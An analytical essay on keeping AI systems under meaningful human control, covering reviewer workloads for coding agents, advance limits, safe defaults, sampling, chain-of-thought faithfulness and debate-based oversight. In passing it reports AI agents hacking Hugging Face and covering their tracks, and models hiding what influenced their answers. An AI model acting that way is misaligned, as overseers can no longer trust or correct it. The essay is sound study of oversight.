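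Written reasons would also be somewhat less effective for targeting decisions. A courier can reply that a stated fact is false, but an officer's reasons might stay in a secret file that nobody disputes. Officers could paste in the same paragraph each time or have software write it. Someone with access to the underlying intelligence would therefore need to check a sample of the reasons and look for contrary evidence, because the target can't.

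### A perimeter for hiring software

The limits on area, duration and number of engagements in the UN's draft of December 2025 would transfer quite easily from weapons to workplaces. For software that screens job applicants, the "area" would be the jobs and groups of applicants it had been tested on. An employer that had tested it on warehouse staff in the Netherlands couldn't use it to choose nurses in Spain without new tests. Authorisation to use the software would expire after a set time or number of decisions, or when the job changed.

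Suppose a company uses software to screen 200 applications a day, and a new form causes the software to misread foreign degrees. If 5% of applicants have a foreign degree and the software rejects them all, it wrongly rejects ten people a day, or 1,250 over about six months (125 working days). If the authorisation ended after every 1,000 applications, and a person then checked a sample of the rejections and found the fault, the error would affect about 50 people.

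Pausing a hiring system at the limit does little harm, because applications can usually wait a day while someone checks them, whereas a weapon that stops searching may let an enemy escape. Employers therefore have less excuse than armies for letting a system run without a limit, although such limits are more familiar in the debate over weapons. They wouldn't replace individual review, since a rejected applicant would still need a way to contest the decision.

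### Is it one problem or several?

One could object that "human control" covers problems with little in common. A driver has to brake in time, a commander has to make a moral and legal judgment, and a worker wants a fair hearing. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticizes AI developers for offering a human in the loop as reassurance without sufficiently examining what oversight means. It cites three problems Eggert finds in the idea of meaningful human control, concerning compliance, dignity and responsibility. Solving one may not help with the others. For instance, a car that obeys every traffic rule deals with compliance, but not with who should answer for a crash.

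How long the requirement is expected to last also varies. In an interview study, *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one participant from the energy industry wanted humans in the loop at first, but planned to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. In a defence project in the same study, national law required human responsibility for lethal decisions however well the technology performed.

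The objection is a good reason not to reduce control to one number. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a weighted score for how well a state can understand a cyber weapon, predict it, override it, intervene in time and audit it afterwards. The paper found no published study that would establish what the weights should be. In a simple average of the five scores, a weapon that left no time to intervene could still get 80% by scoring perfectly on the other four, even though excellent audit records wouldn't make up for having no time to stop an attack on a hospital.

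Separate criteria avoid this and also expose gaps that people in one field may have stopped noticing. Chiodo et al., in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort human involvement into types and find omissions in British and EU law, which focuses on arrangements that may not achieve what lawmakers want. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that requiring approval for each decision gives the strongest control but turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. This applies to both a targeting cell and a fraud team, though their legal duties have almost nothing in common.

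The table shows several such gaps. Only the driving rules set a minimum waiting time, and only the rules on work require that the person affected be given reasons. Level 3 cars must log what their systems do, but the American directive does not expressly require a log of a weapon's choice of targets.

A field may have good reason to leave out a requirement that another field imposes. A gun that has five seconds to stop a missile can't wait ten, and a duty to explain decisions to those they affect doesn't apply when the target is a missile. But the missile's speed doesn't prevent the gun from keeping a log, so a government that wants to leave one out needs some other argument, such as secrecy or cost.

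## Which requirements still work when AI acts faster than its overseers?

A gun that shoots down missiles fires too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Offices have a similar problem with AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task by taking many actions themselves, such as editing files or sending messages. A person could judge almost any one of these actions in time, but there are too many to judge them all.

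### Approving every act

Suppose a company runs 500 agents, each agent takes 60 actions an hour, and a reviewer needs one minute to check an action. The number of reviewers on duty at any moment would have to be

500 × 60 × 1 ÷ 60 = 500

or one for each agent. If a new model makes the agents ten times as fast, the company needs 5,000 reviewers. It could keep the original 500 by cutting each check to six seconds, but they would then have time for little more than clicking "approve".

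*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining minor requests. If she approves every reply, she is more or less doing her own correspondence again, but if she only reads a monthly summary, she may not learn that one reply gave a journalist details of unpublished work.

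### When output outgrows review

Software companies have already run into this problem. Programmers submit code changes as *pull requests*, which a colleague normally reviews before the changes go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

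The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI's code more than their colleagues' code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review and drew slightly more comments. Human review probably shrank because of the volume of code.

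The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which suggests that the missing reviews would not have prevented many obvious failures. But developers reverse a change only if someone notices a fault, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so results may differ at other companies.

Wider data show similar gaps. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. Among people who run fleets of agents, the share of pull requests formally reviewed by another human fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of the accepted pull requests that a person had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got even less scrutiny than core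 members did, which suggests that owners accepting their own work is not the whole explanation.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can choose to have every action approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

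Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them. It recommends that regulators not require approval of every action and focus instead on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent, but the calculation about the 500 reviewers also supports it.

The interruptions are weaker evidence that the monitoring works, because they show how often people stepped in but not how many mistakes they missed. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions mostly come from people who want the task done well, and they may not be looking for harm to anyone else.

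Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. In a separate sample of agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

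The agent itself provided some of the oversight by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps only if the agent recognises when it is unsure.

### Limits set in advance

If people can't approve each action, they can decide beforehand which actions the system may take. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* calls the result a "normative agenda", which contains rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back. The head of the research group might allow her agent to decline routine invitations, forbid it to mention unpublished results, and tell it to forward anything from a journalist to her. After each period of work, she inspects the records and revises the agenda. A human secretary would learn much of this through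 training and conversation, but the group head can't rely on an agent to do the same and has to write it down.

The plan can fail at four points, which the paper calls specification, translation, compliance and inspection. She might forget to mention journalists, her rule might become an instruction that means something else to the software, the agent might break the rule, or she might not read the records that show it did. On this account she must answer for the outcome even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. That standard is demanding for a buyer when the agent's maker knows far more than she does about how it can fail.

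A limit on the number of actions still holds when a machine speeds up, but a time limit weakens because the machine can do more before it expires. An agent that takes one action a minute can take 60 actions in an hour, or 60,000 if it becomes a thousand times faster. If it may send only 50 messages, that maximum stays the same at either speed. For the same reason, the UN expert group's removal of the limit on engagements matters most for the fastest weapons. A limit is also more reliable if something other than the agent enforces it, such as a mail server that refuses the fifty-first message.

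#### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes the most detailed version of this idea, an advance control directive for weapons modelled on patients' instructions for future treatment. She argues that deliberation should happen before the operation because training can't speed up careful deliberation the way it can speed up a pilot's reactions.

Her outline of a directive starts with the weapon's range, sensors and weaknesses, and the conditions it can work in. It then lists the missions the weapon may carry out, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It also sets out which functions the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander is, what to do with a damaged weapon, and what the weapon must record. In one of her less controversial examples, a torpedo is sent to disable a ship. The commander might permit an attack on one class of warship, in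 one stretch of sea, before midnight, and forbid it if another vessel comes within a certain distance.

The commander's signature means little if the staff withheld bad test results. Devitt compares this to medical consent, which isn't valid if the doctor misled the patient. She also wants commanders to take responsibility for what the system fails to do. For example, someone should decide beforehand whether an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission will stop to help a stranded boat, even though stopping would give away its position.

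The medical model is also a reason for caution. Patients have been able to write advance directives since the 1970s, and Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that the documents often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what actually happens. She replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for. This works quite well for a torpedo in open sea, but much less well for a weapon in a city, where the plan would have to cover far more situations.

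A directive also depends on the weapon recognising its situation. A ground vehicle's software might identify an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the enemy has put up cardboard wheels to fool it. A rule about trucks would then fail, but a limit of two shots would still hold. Commanders should therefore rely most on limits that the weapon can check without interpreting the scene, such as a time limit or a maximum number of shots.

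Setting limits in advance removes the ability to respond to a surprise. At the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Soldiers can depart from a plan that is going wrong, but a weapon that did so would defeat the purpose of the directive.

### Safe defaults

Limits set in advance still leave some decisions to a person, who may not answer in time. A safe default determines what the system does if that happens. It works only if waiting does little harm, and the harm from waiting varies a lot between systems.

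| System | If nobody answers | What waiting can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car | It stops | Another car may hit it |
| Dismissal software | The courier's account stays open | A courier who cheats goes on cheating |
| Armed drone over a road | It holds fire | The target may escape |
| Air defence | No harmless option | A missile may kill the people it protects |
| Coding agent | It saves its work and waits | Hours of lost work |

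If Trabucco's imaginary drone had held fire, its targets might have got away, but six noncombatants would have lived.

In air defence, the better default depends on what else is in the sky. Suppose a missile that gets through kills 50 people, a mistaken shot kills the two crew of a friendly jet, and every shot hits. If *p* is the probability that an object is a missile, holding fire costs 50*p* lives on average and firing costs 2(1 − *p*). Firing costs fewer lives if

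*p* > 2 ÷ (2 + 50) ≈ 4%

If the object might instead be an airliner with 176 people aboard, like the one Iran shot down in 2020, the threshold rises to 176 ÷ 226, or about 78%. The crew can't work this out in ten seconds, but a commander can set a stricter default the day before if airliners will be flying. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the law of armed conflict also requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify a target.

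#### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI wants to train a safe default into the models it builds itself. It published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for them on 14 September 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code says a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways humans can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. A model that can finish a task only by working around a rule should therefore fail the task.

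Microsoft's code of conduct for AI models is meant to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). The company asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to train models on the code afterwards. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the issue was urgent because about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July and had at times tried to cover their tracks.

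The rule about failing a task is a good one, because an agent that values finishing above everything else has a reason to treat each safeguard as an obstacle. An agent that accepts shutdown preserves the veto, but someone still has to use it. If the company with 500 agents takes ten minutes to notice a problem and stop them, the agents will already have taken 5,000 actions. Training also doesn't guarantee how agents will behave, so the company would still need a way to cut off their access without their cooperation.

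Stopping isn't always safe either. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could leave doctors unable to find them. Its designers would have to make sure it can complete or undo the current step before stopping, much as a car should avoid stopping in a tunnel.

### Delay before irreversible steps

A company can let agents take reversible actions freely and hold only the others for review. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the 500 agents would take 240 irreversible actions an hour. If each review takes five minutes, the company needs

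240 × 5 ÷ 60 = 20

reviewers, compared with 2,500 for reviews of the same length on every action.

A ten-minute wait before each irreversible step makes the work take about 8% longer. Each agent reaches such a step about once every 125 actions, or roughly every two hours, so the wait turns 125 minutes of work into 135. With a ten-minute wait before every action, the work would take eleven times as long.

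These savings depend on how rare irreversible steps are. Programmers, who can undo most changes, accounted for nearly half of the actions in the sample. If agents in customer service took an irreversible step 20% of the time, the company would again need 500 reviewers.

Someone also has to decide which steps are irreversible, and judging them one at a time can be misleading. A shop can reverse any single price cut, but an agent that makes ten thousand overnight may bankrupt the shop before anyone gets to work. Delaying irreversible steps therefore works better alongside a limit on how many steps the agent can take.

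A delay is useful only if someone can act during it, whether a reviewer or the person affected by the decision. For example, a delivery platform could tell a courier that their account will close in 48 hours and why, and the courier could then point out any mistake while still earning money.

### Sampling and review afterwards

Checking some of the actions afterwards doesn't slow the system down at all. Suppose a fault affects 1% of the 30,000 actions that the company's agents take each hour, and five reviewers check a random sample of 300 at one minute each. The probability that the sample contains at least one faulty action is

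1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Even if reviewers miss 40% of the faults in the cases they check, they have about an 84% chance of catching at least one. The company would probably discover the problem within an hour or two.

By the end of the first hour, though, the agents would have taken about 300 faulty actions, and it would be too late to do more for the people affected than apologize or compensate them. A single disastrous action among the 30,000 has only a 1% chance of being in the sample. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a biased hiring model, but it is very unlikely to prevent a single wrongful air strike.

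Reviewers can catch more mistakes by looking where mistakes are likely. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study of developers, found that 25% used AI to decide which parts of a change deserved attention and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. This saves time, but if the AI that picks the sample tends to miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, it may leave out the worst ones. Choosing part of the sample at random protects against that.

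Sampling also depends on accurate records. The Hugging Face case suggests that agents may try to hide what they have done, so a company should store its logs where the agents can't change them.

### The argument from military speed

All of these substitutes give up something, and many soldiers and arms makers think an army must not give up speed. Devitt cites the military writer Mick Ryan, who lists ever faster planning, decisions and action among the trends of twenty-first-century war. She also quotes the defence company Anduril, which advertises software that lets troops "move with machine speed". The argument is that a side that waits minutes for a human will lose to one that decides in seconds, so a government that insists on human control would hand victory to an enemy that doesn't.

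The argument is right that some decisions can't wait for approval, such as how to respond when a ship is under missile attack or a network is under a fast cyberattack. But in these cases, limits set in advance slow the response very little. The ship's gun can fire immediately at any object that approaches above a certain speed and within a certain distance, as long as the commander has the gun switched on.

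For most other attacks, the importance of the delay from human review depends on its share of the total time. Suppose analysts need ten minutes to find a target, an officer reviews it for two, and the aircraft takes twenty to arrive. Removing the officer cuts the total from 32 minutes to 30, or about 6%. A saving that small seldom decides a battle, and the officer could often do the review while the aircraft is on its way.

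The review's share of the total time grows as the other stages get faster. If software finds the target in one minute and a drone overhead needs one more to strike, a two-minute review takes up half the time. An army that speeds up everything else will face growing pressure to cut the review. But the two minutes matter only if the target is likely to move or attack in that time, so they don't matter for an ammunition depot.

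Mistakes by fast systems can also lead to rules that slow those systems down. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the US Air Force insisted on authorising every shot. Tighter limits at the start might have kept the Patriot useful for longer.

These replies don't remove the fear that an enemy will drop its own checks. Nobody can tell from a missile's flight whether a person approved the launch, so governments would find it hard to verify a promise to keep humans involved. But an army can at least find out whether its own reviews are what slows it down, by logging how long each stage of a strike takes and counting how many targets escape while an officer is deciding.

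## Which requirements still work when AI understands more than its overseers?

Giving an officer or a reviewer more time doesn't help much if the software is still more likely to be right than they are. Overseers who often overrule such a system usually make the results worse, and their power to veto has no effect if they always defer to it.

Suppose an AI system gets 980 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer working alone gets 800 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree in 212 cases. The AI is right in 196 of these and the reviewer in 16. If the reviewer's answer always prevailed, accuracy would fall from 98% to 80%. To improve on the AI, the reviewer has to correct some of its 16 wrong answers without reversing as many of its 196 right ones.

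### Do people and AI decide better together?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. People did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when people were better than the AI in these experiments, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

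*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. The AI helped these people a lot, but they would have done better by copying all its answers.

The losses were mainly in decisions, while people and AI tended to do better together at creating content. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss, which gave some reason to hope that newer AI would work better with people.

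Later experiments have not confirmed this. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, all about generative AI and almost none included in the earlier analysis. People again did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations, but the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the comparisons had tested the AI alone, so the second figure is less certain. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work.

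Oversight may still be useful despite these averages, because most experiments measure ordinary performance, while an overseer may be there to prevent one rare disaster. Results also varied widely between experiments. Combinations of people and AI did relatively better when each handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this comparison can't establish the cause.

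Better AI can also make its overseers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

### Checking an answer without understanding it

An overseer can sometimes check an answer without being able to produce it or even follow it. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for years, and some of the proofs were written in a formal language that a program called a proof checker can verify step by step. A mathematician who runs the checker has to trust it and read the formal statement of the theorem to make sure it expresses the intended claim, but doesn't have to trust the AI or match its ability. Reading the statement is usually much easier than following the proof, but if the statement is wrong, the checker may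 accept a valid proof of a different claim.

The method works because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove. Nobody can state exactly what makes an attack lawful or a dismissal fair. An officer has to judge, without a formula, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A delivery platform could define misconduct as six detours in a week, and software could then prove that a courier's record met the definition. But the proof wouldn't show that the definition was fair, that the GPS data were right or that the road was open.

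Software can still check parts of these decisions, such as whether a planned strike is outside every listed protected site or whether a deduction from a courier's pay matches the rate in the contract. Reviewers can then spend their time on questions that nobody can state formally.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Where no such check exists, overseers often rely on what the AI writes about its own reasoning. Many current models produce a *chain of thought*, a written series of steps, before they answer. Researchers call it *faithful* if it reflects what influenced the answer.

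To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

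*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that changed their answers. The average was 53.9% for hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user. A manager who tells the software that a courier "looks like a cheat" might therefore get a plausible case against the courier that never mentions the remark.

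The result also depends on which text the overseer sees. Using a keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer, but a keyword count can't establish that, because final answers are usually much shorter. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also distinguishes between mentioning a hint and accurately reporting what drove the answer. Still, the gap is a good reason to let reviewers see the reasoning as well as the answer.

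*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own answer about it would change. Success rates rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. In Young's study, which used a different test, a model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. The two results are compatible because a model may be good at predicting what would change its answer but still leave an influence out of its reasoning.

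*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that current tests mostly examine the reasoning a model puts into words, and may miss other computation that also led to the answer. A reviewer should therefore treat written reasons as claims to check. An auditor can check them much as the researchers did, by changing one fact and running the case again. If the software proposes dismissing a courier under one surname but not another, the surname affected the proposal, whatever the written reasons are.

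### Using one AI to check another

A second AI system might find mistakes that a person would miss. In *debate*, which researchers proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. Researchers hope the judge can recognise a flaw once a debater has pointed it out.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about short stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. The debaters could support their arguments with verified quotations.

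| Judge | No help | One AI adviser | Two AI debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Weaker AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

These judges could have understood the text but weren't shown it, so they were more like an officer who hasn't seen the intelligence file than one who can't follow the analysis in it. The debaters' skill also mattered. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges reached 84% accuracy with human debaters and 74% with a single human adviser, but they did no better with AI debaters (78%) than with a single AI adviser (80%).

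*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without giving the debaters any hidden text. People judged pairs of statements about scientific and technical developments that few of them knew much about. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People who talked to a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer, did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When the researchers combined several people's answers after a debate and gave confident answers more weight, accuracy reached 65.3%.

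Debate clearly helped these people, but they still got 42% of two-way choices wrong afterwards. That error rate is far too high for choosing bombing targets, though it might be acceptable for some other purposes.

Companies would also like weaker AI models to act as judges, because people can't judge every decision. Carro and colleagues found no reliable benefit:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
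|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason for such mixed results. In its experiments, a stronger model answered coding and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the criticism without checking it. A single critique worked about as well as a longer debate and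 requires less computation.

The best format may also depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Elasky and colleagues, 2026), having two AI advisers settle their disagreement step by step helped the weakest judges more than debate did, by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did slightly worse. The paper also cites earlier work in which every oversight method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

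Relying on a single AI adviser is riskier. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when one AI adviser argued against what they already believed. Among those who had started with mainstream scientific views, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. A persuasive system can therefore lead people to abandon a correct answer, and a reviewer who sees only the software's case for dismissal is in much the same position.

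A second program that argues the courier's side would be a poor substitute for a hearing if both programs have only the platform's data. That data may leave out something the courier knows, such as that the police had closed a bridge. Two programs that assess a target could similarly rely on the same wrong intelligence.

### A veto over goals and a veto over answers

An overseer can correct a single answer only if they recognise that it is wrong. Deciding what the system is for, and what it must never do, takes much less technical skill. A patient can refuse an operation without knowing how to perform it. A commander who is worse than the software at identifying vehicles can still forbid attacks inside a town. The software's greater accuracy does not entitle it to decide how much risk to the town is acceptable. Similarly, a platform can forbid its software to propose dismissals based on sick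 leave.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, similarly distinguish the power to define a system's goals from final authority over crucial choices, and would keep both with people. The AI could do routine, low-risk work alone. People would supervise its proposals in moderate-risk work and make the final decision in high-risk work, such as surgery or the use of autonomous weapons.

Sorting decisions by risk alone doesn't resolve the dilemma, because the decisions where an AI's mistake would do the most harm are also those where a person's mistaken override would. It also matters whether the person can add something, such as a fact the system lacks or a moral judgment nobody has delegated to it.

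*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reaches a compatible conclusion from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automated machinery. Sheridan gives the supervisor five tasks: planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to do well for long, so supervisors do much of their useful work before the machine starts and after it stops.

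Setting goals still takes some knowledge. A commander who doesn't know that ambulances use a certain road can't judge how much harm a strike on it would do. If the commander learns this only from the AI, the AI can influence the choice of goal by what it includes or leaves out. Someone also has to check whether the system stayed within its limits. Outsiders can use a map to check whether it followed a rule against strikes inside the town, but they would have great difficulty checking whether it followed an instruction to "minimise harm".

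A narrower veto over single answers could also reduce the damage from mistaken overrides. A reviewer might overrule the AI only after finding a relevant fact it didn't have or a limit it had broken. Suppose the reviewer in the opening example finds such a reason in 15 of the 212 disagreements and is right in 12 of them. Overruling the AI only in those 15 cases raises the number of correct decisions from 980 to 989.

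This rule could silence a reviewer who senses a mistake but can't yet say what it is. The reviewer could instead be allowed to pause the decision and ask for a second opinion, at least where waiting does little harm. A pause is much easier to justify than a reversal, because the reviewer only has to show that the case needs another look.

### Answering for what one could not judge

Suppose a hospital director buys software that reads scans better than the hospital's doctors, and it misses a tumour. The director couldn't have recognised the mistake, and perhaps nobody else at the hospital could have. It would be unfair to blame the director for the misread scan, but the director should still answer some questions.

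*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* would hold the director answerable even without fault, just as it holds the research group's head answerable for her email agent. Under this "strict moral answerability", the director owes an account to the people affected. The director can explain why the hospital bought the software, which patients it was unsuitable for, what the tests showed and how the hospital responded to earlier complaints, all of which the director was able to judge. If the tests were plainly inadequate, the director also deserves blame.

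The same approach would give different responsibilities to the commander who authorises a targeting system and the officer who approves its recommendations. The commander can answer for how the system was tested and what limits were placed on its use, while the officer can answer for ignoring a contrary report, but not for missing an error that no available evidence revealed. If the officer still had to certify every target as lawful, they would be signing for judgments they could not make.

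Liu and Xu argue that responsibility is easier to assign if people can show that they met their reasonable duties of control. This protects conscientious overseers, but it could also leave a victim with no one to hold responsible if everyone followed the procedure. Victims should therefore be compensated even when no one can be blamed, as they are under Britain's rules on automated vehicles.

Compensation doesn't meet the tracing condition, though. If nobody understands a system well enough to knowingly accept responsibility for it, that is a reason not to use it for decisions of this kind, even if its average results are excellent.

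### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued about how much people should eventually hand over to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

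Three days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

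Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. But he expected "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people made worse decisions.

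Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should never give up its legitimacy or self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but distinguished it from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026).

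In an October lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will sideline humans. He said people shared it because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he said, as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He conceded that he might be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". He later published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

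The two sides are closer than these quotations suggest. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". All of these companies are also building systems that do more work with less supervision.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful and resembles the one between setting goals and correcting answers. It works well for driving, where passengers choose the destination and crash statistics show whether the car drives better than they do. It works less well for choosing a target or dismissing a courier, because each is both a task and an exercise of power over someone. They also have no equivalent of crash statistics, because people disagree about which attacks are proportionate and which dismissals are fair.

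Wang and Altman's language doesn't settle such cases either. An officer who approves every recommendation because the software is usually right formally has "control", and nobody has announced a handover. Authority can also move to AI through many small decisions about tasks. Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Amodei accepts that AI that builds its own successors may need limits, but according to The Straits Times, he didn't say what those limits should be.
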